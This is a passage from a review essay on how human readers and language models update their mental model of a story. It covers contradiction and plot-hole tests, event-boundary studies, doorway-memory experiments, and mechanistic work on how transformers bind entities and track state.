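The slowdown also goes away if a story gives enough support to the new state. In *Updating situation models* (Gueraud, Harmon and Peracchi, 2005), the old trait no longer slowed readers down when they got several sentences about how a character used to be and an equal number about how she is now. A reason for the change can have the same effect in fewer words. Richter and Singer report that when readers learned Mary had given up vegetarianism on her doctor's advice, they read about her cheeseburger as quickly as if she had always loved junk food. Steiner found that skilled readers used causal information to update, while less skilled readers still had trouble with the outdated fact.

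A more sensitive test suggests that the old fact can come back to mind even when reading does not slow down. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* (Schüler, Blinova and Frick, 2026) describes the method. People read a story in which, for example, Terry decides to buy an oboe and then buys a cello instead. They verify a statement about the outdated information either just before or just after a target sentence about the new information. If the target sentence calls the old fact to mind, they should answer faster after it than before it. In earlier experiments by Kendeou and colleagues, one sentence of explanation removed the slowdown in reading, but people still answered faster after the target sentence. It took three sentences to remove that difference too.

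Schüler and colleagues ran this test on 322 people, and then on 357 others whose stories also included causal explanations. They wanted to know whether a picture of the new state would suppress the old state. The picture made no difference, and in both experiments people answered faster after the target sentence.

Readers can still update their situation models, and Schüler and colleagues point out that many can correctly say that Terry bought a cello. The memory-based side claims only that a reader can have the right situation model and still be influenced by an old fact, not that readers confuse the oboe with the cello. The evidence leans that way, and the strength of the influence depends on how well the story explains the change.

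### Giving the stories to language models

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave six open language models 25 pairs of stories like Mary's. Eighteen pairs came from a reading study by Rizzella and O'Brien. De Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with Claude's help and revised them with feedback from psychologists.

The first measure was perplexity at the target sentence. Perplexity is high when a model gives text a low probability. All six models had higher average perplexity when the target conflicted with the earlier passage. This is roughly equivalent to a reader slowing down, and psychologists know that people ordinarily read high-perplexity text more slowly.

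Next, they trained probes to tell conflicting stories from coherent ones. A probe that read the hidden state at the last token of the target sentence was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. A probe that read the last token of the story did much worse, especially on the smaller models. They kept both versions of each story in the same fold, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a story from training. Still, a probe trained on so few stories may have learned a feature that only correlates with conflict.

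Finally, the models rated how coherent each story was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Each story's score was the average over 30 prompts that differed in wording or formatting.

| Model | Coherent stories | Conflicting stories | Difference between the two | Difference as published | Probe at target | Probe at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 85.0% | 66.7% |
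| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.66 | 94.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 95.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 85.0% | 60.0% |

Five of the six published differences do not match the published means, and only Qwen3's mismatch is small enough to be due to rounding. The largest errors are in the two Llama 3.1 rows. The main finding still holds, because only two models separate the stories by more than a point on either set of figures, but the best model did somewhat better than the 1.66 that the paper reports in its text.

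Every model rated the conflicting stories above neutral on average. Asking for a true or false answer did not help, and ratings of the stories' quality differed by at most 0.39. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes led them to report problems that weren't there. Qwen3, for instance, flagged a character's extra workouts before and after his walks as odd.

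It is less clear that these ratings are bad. A vegetarian can lapse and order a cheeseburger, so a story in which this happens without comment is strange but not impossible. Many of the stories may contain even milder conflicts. *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (Rizzella and O'Brien, 2024) used target sentences that fitted the character's present situation but clashed with a future one. In the example that de Langis and colleagues print, Tim puts on old faded jeans although he is due to go to a formal restaurant. A rating of 5 out of 7 for that story doesn't seem absurd. De Langis and colleagues did not collect ratings from people, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Since people who are asked to judge every sentence miss nearly half of the inconsistent ones, a good score may be lower than one would expect.

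De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker probes at the end of the story. The distinction may fade as the model processes the rest of the text. Or it may stay in the hidden states at the target sentence, where attention can still reach it, without the model copying it to later tokens.

In a transformer, the two explanations differ less than they seem to. Later tokens cannot change the hidden states of earlier ones, so whatever the model computed at the mention of the cheeseburger is still there when the story ends. "Fading" can only mean that the hidden states of later tokens contain less of that information. The important question is whether the model retrieves it when asked for a rating. The probe cannot test this because it reads the last token of the story, before the question arrives.

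As evidence for fading, de Langis and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B had the best probe result at the end and also gave the best ratings. But Qwen 2.5 72B tied with it on the probe, and its ratings separated the stories by only 0.68 points. Qwen3 8B had one of the weakest probe results at the end but the second-largest gap in ratings. With only six models, these exceptions leave little evidence of a pattern. Activation patching would be a better test. If replacing the target sentence's hidden states with those from the coherent version raises the rating, then the rating depends on those states.

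De Langis and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected surprise rather than contradiction, since good stories often include surprising events that contradict nothing. Word association alone could also produce the same result, because the word "cheeseburger" is less likely after a paragraph about cauliflower, regardless of which character is ordering.

De Langis and colleagues did not use the psychologists' corrected stories, which would help here. The version in which Joan's claim was a joke contains nearly all the vegetarian vocabulary, but nothing in it conflicts with the order. The cheeseburger should be almost as surprising as in the true vegetarian version to a model that matches words, but less surprising to one that represents Mary's actual diet. The human results suggest that a little remaining surprise would not be a problem.

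### Settings and characters

De Langis and colleagues also divided the conflicts into two kinds. In ten pairs, an event clashes with the setting, as Tim's jeans do. In the other fifteen, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. They report that models are more sensitive to clashes with the setting and that human readers show no such difference. They suggest that models rely more on general knowledge of how restaurants work than on what a story has established about a particular person.

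The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The perplexity result depends on measuring the gap by subtraction. Even in the coherent versions, the target sentences in the setting stories were harder for the models to predict, with perplexities two to three times as high. Subtraction usually gives a larger gap when the starting perplexity is higher. The table shows ratios instead, calculated from the average perplexities that de Langis and colleagues give for the original 18 pairs.

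| Model | Trait conflicts: conflicting ÷ coherent | Setting conflicts: conflicting ÷ coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.49 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.18 | 1.90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.72 | 2.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 1.84 | 2.12 |

Ratios are the fairer way to compare perplexities because perplexity is an exponential measure. The ratio is larger for traits in two models, close to even in two, and clearly larger for settings in two. Probes separated the setting stories better than the trait stories. This is the stronger half of the evidence, but the probes were trained on very small sets of ten and fifteen pairs.

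The comparison with people has a different problem. It uses average reading times for the target sentences, which did not differ significantly between the setting stories (1,968 milliseconds) and the trait stories (1,914 milliseconds). These averages do not show how much a conflict slowed people down in each kind of story, which De Langis and colleagues did not test because the human data were too sparse. Rizzella and O'Brien also found that when the relevant information was in the background, the disruption sometimes came one sentence late, so a measure taken only at the target sentence would miss it.

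### Plot holes

The contradiction paradigm uses short stories that psychologists wrote for experiments. Real fiction also has plot holes, such as Dr Watson's war wound, which Conan Doyle put in two different places. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tests whether language models can find such errors in stories that people wrote for readers.

A continuity error can be defined as a statement that the rest of the story rules out. If F is the set of everything true in the story, a statement φ is a continuity error when F without φ implies that φ is false. If one chapter puts a character's wound in the shoulder and another puts it in the leg, each statement is an error relative to the other, so a test has to ask the model to identify both.

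To make stories with known errors, they used GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to edit old ones. The procedure has these steps:

1. Split the story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and setting, and keep those that matter moderately to the later plot. Negating a trivial fact would change nothing, and negating a central one would turn the story into nonsense.
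3. Rewrite the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Show a model the changed lines, ask five times whether they create an error, and keep the story only if it agrees at least four times.
6. Have at least three people check the result, and keep it if most of them agree that the error is real.

People checked roughly 300 stories and about 70% passed, leaving 207 with a plot hole. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unaltered originals, for a total of 414 stories. Most are fairy tales, myths and legends, and the average length is 731 words.

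The simpler task is to decide whether a story has a plot hole. In the harder one, the model must also identify the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. The localisation score gives credit for saying that a clean story has no error, but gives credit for a flawed story only if the model identifies the right sentences. Always answering "no error" therefore scores 0.50, and a model that reports many false plot holes can score lower than that.

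Nine undergraduates studying English provided the human baseline on 50 of the stories. They were right 76% of the time and scored 0.68 on localisation. The group was small, so these figures are rough, but they show that people also find the task hard.

| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: localisation | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.51 |
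| People | 76% | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 0.58 | 56% | 0.42 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 0.47 | 45% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 0.38 | 53% | 0.16 |

The long stories are a second set of 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, averaging 2,703. Nearly every model performed close to chance on them. On localisation, only o1 and GPT-4-turbo scored higher than always answering "no error", and GPT-4-turbo did so by only 0.02. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do.

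More reasoning didn't help much. Going from low to high effort made o3-mini write over five times as much. Its accuracy on the short stories rose from 55% to 63%, but its score for locating the contradictions fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept building on it. They also point out that the number of possible contradictions grows at least with the square of the number of sentences. At fifteen words a sentence, a 731-word story has about 1,200 pairs of sentences and a 2,703-word story has about 16,000, so checking every pair in writing would be impractical.

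Comparing pairs of sentences is not enough to find contradictions in a story. Ahuja and colleagues took a smaller model trained to detect contradictions between two sentences and ran it on every pair in each story. It scored 0.04 on localisation, because sentences that seem to clash on their own are often consistent in context. The large models made subtler mistakes of this kind, such as treating a bluffing character as a continuity error, miscounting who was still alive, and objecting to magic in fairy tales. The students rarely made these errors. They mostly overlooked details, and had higher precision and lower recall than the best models.

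Models could also use shortcuts on this test, which matter more as scores rise. A language model wrote the altered lines in every flawed story, while the clean stories are entirely human, so a system might detect the change in style without following the plot. The stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a model that has memorized the original could notice the altered line. The 2025 models scored too low for either shortcut to have helped them much. Shortcuts also help less when a model must find the sentence that the altered line contradicts, rather than just answer yes or no. Still, the test would be fairer if a model had rewritten some of the clean stories from start to finish without introducing contradictions.

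Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, used the yes-or-no version to train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for each right answer. This improved their performance, and a method that replaced some of the written reasoning with vectors kept most of the gain while using far fewer tokens. The shortcuts are more of a concern when models are trained on such items, because the reward reinforces any trick that produces the right answer.

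### Longer stories and newer models

Many newer tests look for errors in stories that models write. Ahuja and colleagues had already tried this on a small scale. Their best detector flagged 14% of the original tales and 27% to 53% of the modern retellings that different models wrote. Some of the flags on the original tales were presumably false alarms, so the increase from originals to retellings means more than the rates themselves. In one summary, a model left out the moment when a dragon's brothers wake him, so he chases the prince in the middle of a year-long sleep.

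*Lost in Stories* (2026) does this on a larger scale. It turns stories from seven public collections into writing assignments, such as continuing a fragment or expanding a short plot, and uses a language model to find and classify inconsistencies in the resulting stories. The scores depend on how accurate this judge is, and two 2026 papers tested the accuracy of such judges.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports the more encouraging result. The researchers checked whether their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, overlooked errors in very long stories, which would make the stories seem more consistent than they were. They planted pairs of contradictory statements in stories of several lengths, 30 pairs per length. The judge found all 30 in stories tens of thousands of words long, and neither the length of the story nor the distance between the two statements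 made a significant difference. This looks like a large improvement on the near-chance scores of 2025 on stories of under 4,000 words.

Some of the difference comes from the test, though. The planted statements were explicit and made sense on their own, so a reader could see the conflict by comparing them. Each pair also carried a unique marker that appeared exactly twice in the story, which allowed automatic scoring but may have made the pair easier to find. As controls, the researchers planted six pairs that did not conflict, and in the longest-range test above the judge wrongly reported two of them as contradictions. Six controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but the two errors suggest that the judge may have been reacting partly to the oddness of the planted sentences.

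*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human readers on 36 stories that three writing systems produced for the *Lost in Stories* assignments. The readers confirmed five errors, counting each type once per story. The judge found four of them and also reported four errors that the readers rejected. If half of a judge's reports are wrong, a small difference between two writing systems' scores may come only from false alarms.

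Two statements that explicitly contradict each other mainly test whether a model can find and compare them. A test of whether the model keeps track of a situation should use a contradiction that depends on a change between the two statements. Suppose a coin is in Box 1, and someone later moves everything in Box 1 to Box 2. Many pages after that, a character takes the coin out of Box 1. The first and last statements are consistent with each other, and the one about the move never mentions the coin. A control story would leave out the move or have someone put the coin back in Box 1 before the character takes it out. The model should report a problem only in the original story.

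## Event boundaries in readers and in language models

When a character in a story goes home or a day passes, much of what the reader had in mind stops mattering, even though nothing has contradicted it. Psychologists call the point where one event seems to end and another to begin an event boundary, and a situation model should change most there. Language models are good at marking event boundaries when asked. It is harder to say whether anything changes inside the models at these points, and few experiments have tested this.

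### Finding the boundaries

The usual way to find event boundaries, in use since the 1970s, is to have people press a button or draw a line whenever they feel that one event has ended and another has begun. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) used the button presses of 205 people who had listened to "Pieman", a story of seven and a half minutes. One listener marked 3 boundaries and another marked 86, but the presses clustered around the same moments. Averaging them gave 19 clear peaks, which researchers treat as the consensus.

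People who mark event boundaries where most others do also tend to remember the material better, as Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because attentive people do better at both tasks.

Other measures use timing rather than judgements. Experimenters time how long people take to read the sentence at the boundary, or they interrupt the story with a phrase such as "dimly lit room" and ask whether it appeared earlier. A slow answer suggests that the phrase was no longer part of the reader's active model and had to be retrieved from long-term memory.

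### Changing one thing or starting again

Suppose a character named Elvira, who has a beehive hairdo, is watching films on a big television in a basement, then walks up to the kitchen for a glass of milk. *Situation Model Updating in Young and Older Adults* (Bailey and Zacks, 2015) uses this example to set out two accounts of what a reader does next.

According to the event-indexing model, a reader tracks five dimensions of a situation and updates only the one that has changed. When Elvira moves from the basement to the kitchen, for example, the basement television becomes harder to recall, but her hairdo does not. Psychologists call this incremental updating.

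Event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues put forward in 2007, holds that people use their model of the current event to predict what will happen next. Delogu, Drenhaus and Crocker (2017), in *On the predictability of event boundaries in discourse*, repeat Zacks's example of watching someone put on a pair of shoes. After the person ties the first shoe, it is easy to predict that they will tie the second. After the second, a model of shoe-tying no longer helps, and predictions get worse. According to the theory, this rise in prediction error makes the viewer discard the whole model and build a new one, which is called global updating, and the viewer perceives a boundary. Elvira's hairdo should then be as hard to recall as the television, even though nothing has happened to the hairdo.

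The word "incremental" is misleading here because both kinds of updating happen while a person reads, before any question is asked. Both would therefore count as incremental tracking in a language model.

Under both accounts, reading should slow when the situation changes. If readers revise one dimension at a time, the delay should grow with the number of dimensions that change. If they rebuild the whole situation model, the delay at a boundary should be large even when only one dimension changes. Measuring readers' access to earlier information distinguishes the accounts more clearly.

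| What the reader does when Elvira changes rooms | Probe about the basement | Probe about her hairdo |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental updating | slower | no slower |
| Global updating | slower | equally slow |
| Some of each | slowest | somewhat slower |
| No updating | no slower | no slower |

The theories are less opposed than they appear in the table, since neither denies that the other process can occur. Morton Ann Gernsbacher's 1990 structure-building framework already included both, with readers mapping new information onto the current structure when the two overlap and starting a new structure when they don't.

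### Evidence for a mixture

Many older experiments fit either account. In one, Rinck and Bower had people memorise a building's layout and then read about a character walking through it. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* recounts that people were slower to recognise objects from rooms the character had left. Other studies found that places and objects became less available after a phrase like "An hour later". This looks like global updating, but Bailey and Zacks point out that a jump in time often implies a change of place too.

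They therefore wrote eight long stories in which a key sentence changed only the character, only the place, or neither. A phrase about a character or a place came first, followed by three filler sentences, the key sentence and the probe. Thirty-seven younger and 37 older adults read the stories. The older readers answered more slowly after a change, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It made no difference whether the probe concerned the thing that had changed, which is the pattern of global updating.

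The younger readers' averages fit incremental updating. They were equally fast after no change and after a change in the other dimension, and slower after a change in the probed dimension. These differences were not statistically significant, though, and Bailey and Zacks call the result a statistically weak mixture. Neither group became less accurate after a change. A change of place didn't slow either group's reading, although other young adults who read the same stories tended to mark sentences with such a change as event boundaries.

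In *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana (2025) gave Spanish translations of four of these stories to 82 Chilean adults and recorded their eye movements. This time readers looked longer at sentences that changed the character or the place. But older and younger readers slowed by similar amounts, so the experiment added no evidence that the two groups update differently.

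The most direct evidence for a mixture comes from Kurby and Zacks (2012), who asked people to think aloud as they read. People tended to mention only the dimension that had just changed when they were in the middle of an event, but several dimensions at a boundary.

Brich, Papenmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Construction or updating?*, found a similar split with 80 students and wordless picture stories. They sometimes put a blank in place of a picture that linked two others. When the same event carried on afterwards, the blank made people spend longer on the next picture, presumably because they were working out what they had missed. When the next picture came from a different part of the material and began a new event, people took longer still, but the blank made no difference, as would be expected if they were starting a new model and had no gap to fill. However, the new events began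 with abrupt jumps to unrelated pictures, which are rare in ordinary stories.

Delogu and colleagues tested the role of prediction by recording the brain responses of 20 German speakers. In one story, Jörn washes some plates and then starts either to dry them or to jog. As expected, jogging produced a larger response of the kind that unexpected words usually produce. If it also forced readers to rebuild their situation model, it should have increased a later response that researchers link to revising one's picture of the story, but it did not reliably do so. That later response varied with how fully the story had described the washing-up, and only at some electrodes. Perhaps readers prepare for a boundary when an activity seems finished, whatever comes next.

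Together, these studies make a mixture of the two accounts more likely than either account alone. The effects are small, so any single experiment is weak evidence.

### Walking through doorways

The best-known evidence for global updating comes from studies of people moving through rooms. In Radvansky and Copeland (2006), people played a computer game in which they carried objects from one table to another, either across the same room or through a door. Halfway there, the name of an object such as "red cube" appeared, and players had to say whether it was the one they were carrying or had just put down. They made more errors after passing through a door, even about the object they were still carrying. That object had not changed, so players who updated only their location should have remembered it equally well in both cases.

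Later experiments, many of them by the same group, reported the effect with pictures instead of words, in real rooms, with transparent walls, and even when people only imagined walking. In *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments and mostly failed to find it.

In the first experiment, 29 people wore virtual-reality headsets, and every room looked the same. In the original game the walls had differed in colour, so going through a door always changed the scenery too. People recognised about 95% of the objects whether or not they had gone through a door. Scores that high leave little room for an effect, so in the second experiment 45 people counted backwards while they moved. Recognition fell to about 82%, again with or without a door.

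The door did raise the rate of false alarms. Some probes combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other, such as "blue cone" for someone who had been handling a blue cube and a red cone. People wrongly accepted 38% of these after passing through a door and 30% otherwise. This is a failure of binding, in which people remembered the colours and shapes but were less sure which went together.

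The last two experiments used a real corridor, with or without curtains across it. Twenty-six people watched a video of someone walking down it and another 26 walked it themselves, all while trying to remember the arrangement of 16 butterfly photographs. The curtains changed their scores by less than half a percentage point.

McFadyen and colleagues note that some earlier studies had so few trials that a difference of 5 to 10% amounted to one or two answers. However, participants in their headset experiments did not steer, and earlier work had found a doorway effect about half as large when people moved passively. Arranging photographs is also a different test from recognising a named object. More recently, *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment* reported a small effect on memory for the order of objects. In its control group, people were 8.2 percentage points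 better at ordering neighbouring objects from the same room than objects on either side of a door, a result at the threshold of significance. Doorways probably affect memory, but they are weaker evidence for global updating than their fame suggests.

### Language models as judges of boundaries

Michelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3 to copy a story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. To score the result, they marked each sentence ending 1 if it was a boundary and 0 if it was not. The Hamming distance between two such lists is the proportion of sentence endings on which the lists differ. They measured how far GPT-3's list and each individual listener's list were from the listeners' consensus.

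For the first hearing of "Pieman", GPT-3's event boundaries were closer to the consensus than the average listener's were. For the second hearing, when people knew the story and agreed more, GPT-3 and the average listener were about equally close. Asking GPT-3 for "long" events brought its boundaries closer to the consensus for both hearings.

The comparison with individual listeners hides a weakness in this measure. The published distances for "Pieman" are all multiples of 1/94, so the story must have 94 sentence endings. An annotator who marked no boundaries would disagree with the consensus only at its 19 or 20 boundaries. The last row of the table gives that annotator's score.

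| Answer | Distance from consensus, first hearing | Distance from consensus, second hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Average listener | 0.281 | 0.252 |
| GPT-3, asked for events | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| GPT-3, asked for long events | 0.230 | 0.199 |
| No boundaries marked | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The empty answer scores better than the average listener both times, and better than GPT-3 in three of the four comparisons. Being closer to the consensus than an individual person is therefore a low bar on this measure. Still, Michelmann and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentences many times and found that GPT-3's boundaries fitted the consensus better than chance in most of their comparisons. By the published counts, GPT-3 shared eight or nine boundaries with the consensus on the first hearing, compared with between four and five expected from random placement.

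Panela and colleagues used a better measure with newer models. Twenty people read three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, printed without paragraph breaks, and drew a line wherever a large event ended. GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 segmented the same passages 20 times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers coded the boundaries from each reader and each run as a list, with a 1 for every word that followed a boundary and a 0 for every other word.

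Panela and colleagues measured agreement by correlating each reader's list with the average of the other readers' lists, which gave a baseline for how well people agree. They then correlated each reader's list with the average of the model's runs. Readers generally agreed more with GPT-4 at the two lower temperatures than with one another.

They also randomly split the readers into two groups of ten, 100 times, and counted how many boundaries the groups shared. A group of ten GPT-4 runs matched a group of readers better than the other group of readers did, again only at the two lower temperatures. LLaMA 3.0 matched the readers less well at every temperature and marked too many boundaries.

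People agree more with GPT-4 than with each other partly because GPT-4 gives nearly the same answer every time at low temperature, whereas each of the ten readers adds stray marks. The second comparison also counts every peak in a group's average as a boundary and divides by the length of the shorter list, so a model that reliably marks a few obvious places will score well. GPT-4 is less noisy than an individual reader at judging where people in general put boundaries, which is useful to researchers who need stories annotated. Eleven other readers were confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real but undecided about marks placed in the middle of events.

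### Marking a boundary and reorganising at it

The evidence for GPT-3 and GPT-4 consists only of the boundaries they mark when asked, which does not show that a language model reorganises its own state at a boundary. In the human research, people press a button to mark boundaries, and these presses matter because they coincide with effects in people who were not asked to look for boundaries, such as slower reading or slower access to earlier facts.

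Pattern retrieval alone could produce this segmentation. Training text is full of paragraph and chapter breaks, and phrases like "the next morning" often follow them. A model that has learned where writers start new lines can segment a story well without representing where the characters are. If the story is a published memoir, the model might have memorized the original paragraph breaks, which the human readers could not see.

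Reorganising is also less useful to a transformer than to a person. People have limited working memory, so clearing out an old scene makes room for the next. A transformer keeps the old scene's hidden states regardless, so it could reorganise only by having later tokens use them less or differently.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured something close to this. They changed one word in a text and recorded how much each later hidden state changed. The influence of the word at position k on position j is

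Θ(j, k) = average of | a(j) − a′(j) |

where a(j) is one number in the hidden state at position j, a′(j) is the same number after the swap at k, and the average runs over many texts. How this influence falls with distance is the model's integration window.

The test used sequences of five 12-word sentences with the punctuation and capitals removed. It compared the influence of a sentence's first word with that of the last word of the previous sentence, at the same distances. In the early layers of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, the two words had about equal influence. In the later layers, the word before the boundary had clearly less. The average drop rose from 0.003 in the first layer to 0.074 in the twelfth. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed the same trend, but an untrained GPT-2 did not, so the models had learned it from text.

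This is the best evidence that models treat text differently after a boundary, but the boundaries were sentence endings. When Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested paragraph boundaries, the drop was no larger than between sentences within a paragraph. That test was weak because the paragraphs came from ChatGPT and did not always change topic. An effect of the same size after every sentence is more likely to reflect grammar than the end of an event.

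*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) compares a language model with human readers. People reading stories one word at a time slowed down on the last word of a sentence. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, processed the same stories, its hidden states followed a straighter path from word to word at that point, and the largest jump between neighbouring words came immediately afterwards. Whether a word ended a sentence helped to predict the shape of the path well beyond what the difficulty of the words explained, but it hardly helped to predict how unlikely the model rated the next word. The study measured only one model, and although it shows that hidden states change at sentence endings, it does not show whether earlier facts become easier or harder to use.

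In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 2,000 stories and used another model to find the main events. Probes on the hidden states at the end of each event predicted above the baseline rate whether the next few events would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The probes beat predictions from the text alone only for the very next event. These results are evidence about how the model represents upcoming events, but they provide little evidence about what it does with the scene that has just ended.

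### A test of access across a boundary

A better test would copy the design of Bailey and Zacks. It would check recall of the same fact after two stretches of text of equal length, one with an event boundary and one without.

For example, a story could begin: "Nora was in the workshop, wearing a green scarf. There was a blue radio on the shelf. She was sanding the legs of an old table." In one version, she then turns the table over and sands the other side. In the second, she locks up and walks home along the river. Both versions continue with "She was getting hungry", and the tester then asks for the colour of the scarf or the radio. The correct answers don't change between versions, and the tester should match the sentences in length so that each fact is the same number of tokens from the question in both.

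The tester should compare the probabilities the model gives to "green" and "blue", because any current model would get both colours right and accuracy would show no difference. Both words are in the story, so the model has to match each colour to the right object. If walking home lowers the probability of the correct colour for the radio but not for the scarf, the model is updating only the place. If it lowers both, that looks more like global updating. If it lowers neither, the test gives no evidence that the model reorganises anything, which is what one would expect from a system that goes back over the text for each question.

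A question could prompt the model to gather the information it needs, so it is worth measuring the boundary's effect before asking one. The tester could change "green" to "red" in the opening sentence and record how much the hidden states change at "She was getting hungry", as Skrill and Norman-Haignere did with their sentences. A larger drop in the word's influence after the walk home would show that the boundary affected the model while it was still reading.

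The test needs two controls. First, people should mark the event boundaries in the same stories, to confirm that walking home counts as one and turning the table over does not. Second, one version should include a surprise that doesn't start a new event, such as Nora finding her own name carved under the table. Otherwise, a reaction to surprise could be mistaken for a reaction to the end of an event.

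A model may have less access to the old scene simply because it has forgotten it, so the tester also needs to ask about the new scene. After the walk home, a model that has reorganised its state should give a low probability to Nora being in the workshop, even though the story names the workshop and never states that she has left it.

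## How transformers work out the current state

Whether a language model reorganises its state when Nora walks home depends on whether it has such a state and, if so, what form it takes. Several research teams have investigated this in open models, mostly by replacing hidden states and checking how the answer changes. They largely agree on how a model links an object to its box when nothing moves, but not on how it handles movement.

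### Tags that link an object to its box

Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and must then name Bob's city. The model learned both capitals in training, but only the text connects Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models store this connection by adding matching tags to the hidden states for Bob and Thailand. To answer, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's. Each tag is a vector, so an experimenter can move it without changing the word it belongs to.

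Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging hidden states over many texts. They then added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which swapped the tags without changing the countries. Before the swap, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was right at least 99% of the time. Afterward, it was right 0% of the time about the first person and 3% about the second, because it now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%, and adding random vectors had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

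Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how the lookup happens. In one of their stories, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The hidden state for each drink contains tags for its person and container, which serve as an address. When the model is asked about Carla and her container, it builds a pointer from the same tags at the last token, and attention uses the pointer to find the matching address. This gives the model the drink's place in the story ("the second drink"). Another lookup of the same kind then retrieves the word "coffee".

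One of their patching experiments separates these two lookups. They wrote another story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea, then copied the last token's hidden state from that story into a run on the coffee story. Copying it from a layer after the 56th in Llama 3 70B changed the answer to tea. Copying it from a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied state must have contained something like "the first drink" and not yet a word. The results were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

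A transformer processes a story without access to the question that follows it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why the model stores an address with each fact instead of answering every possible question in advance.

A person's place in the list is a poor guide when the list is long. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In a second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. They copied the last token's hidden state from the second text into a run on the first. If that state contains Ann's place in the list, the answer should become "jam", because Joe is second in the first text. If it contains her name, the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

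The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 pairs in the list, place alone decided the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, the models relied more on the name and the direct pointer. Place explained only about 20% of answers there, and many of the others came from places neighbouring the right one. A formula combining the three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' next-word probabilities. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

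Nothing changes in any of these stories. The text states every fact that the questions ask about, so a system that stored only the textbase could answer them all. Tags and lookbacks explain recall well, but state tracking also requires updating facts when something changes.

### Four ways to apply a series of changes

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues studied state changes without a story. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and trained models to output the current order after each rearrangement. They mostly used Pythia with 160 million parameters, along with larger Pythia models and several sizes of GPT-2.

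Researchers have considered four algorithms that a transformer might learn for tracking the order of objects as they are rearranged. One of them uses parity. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

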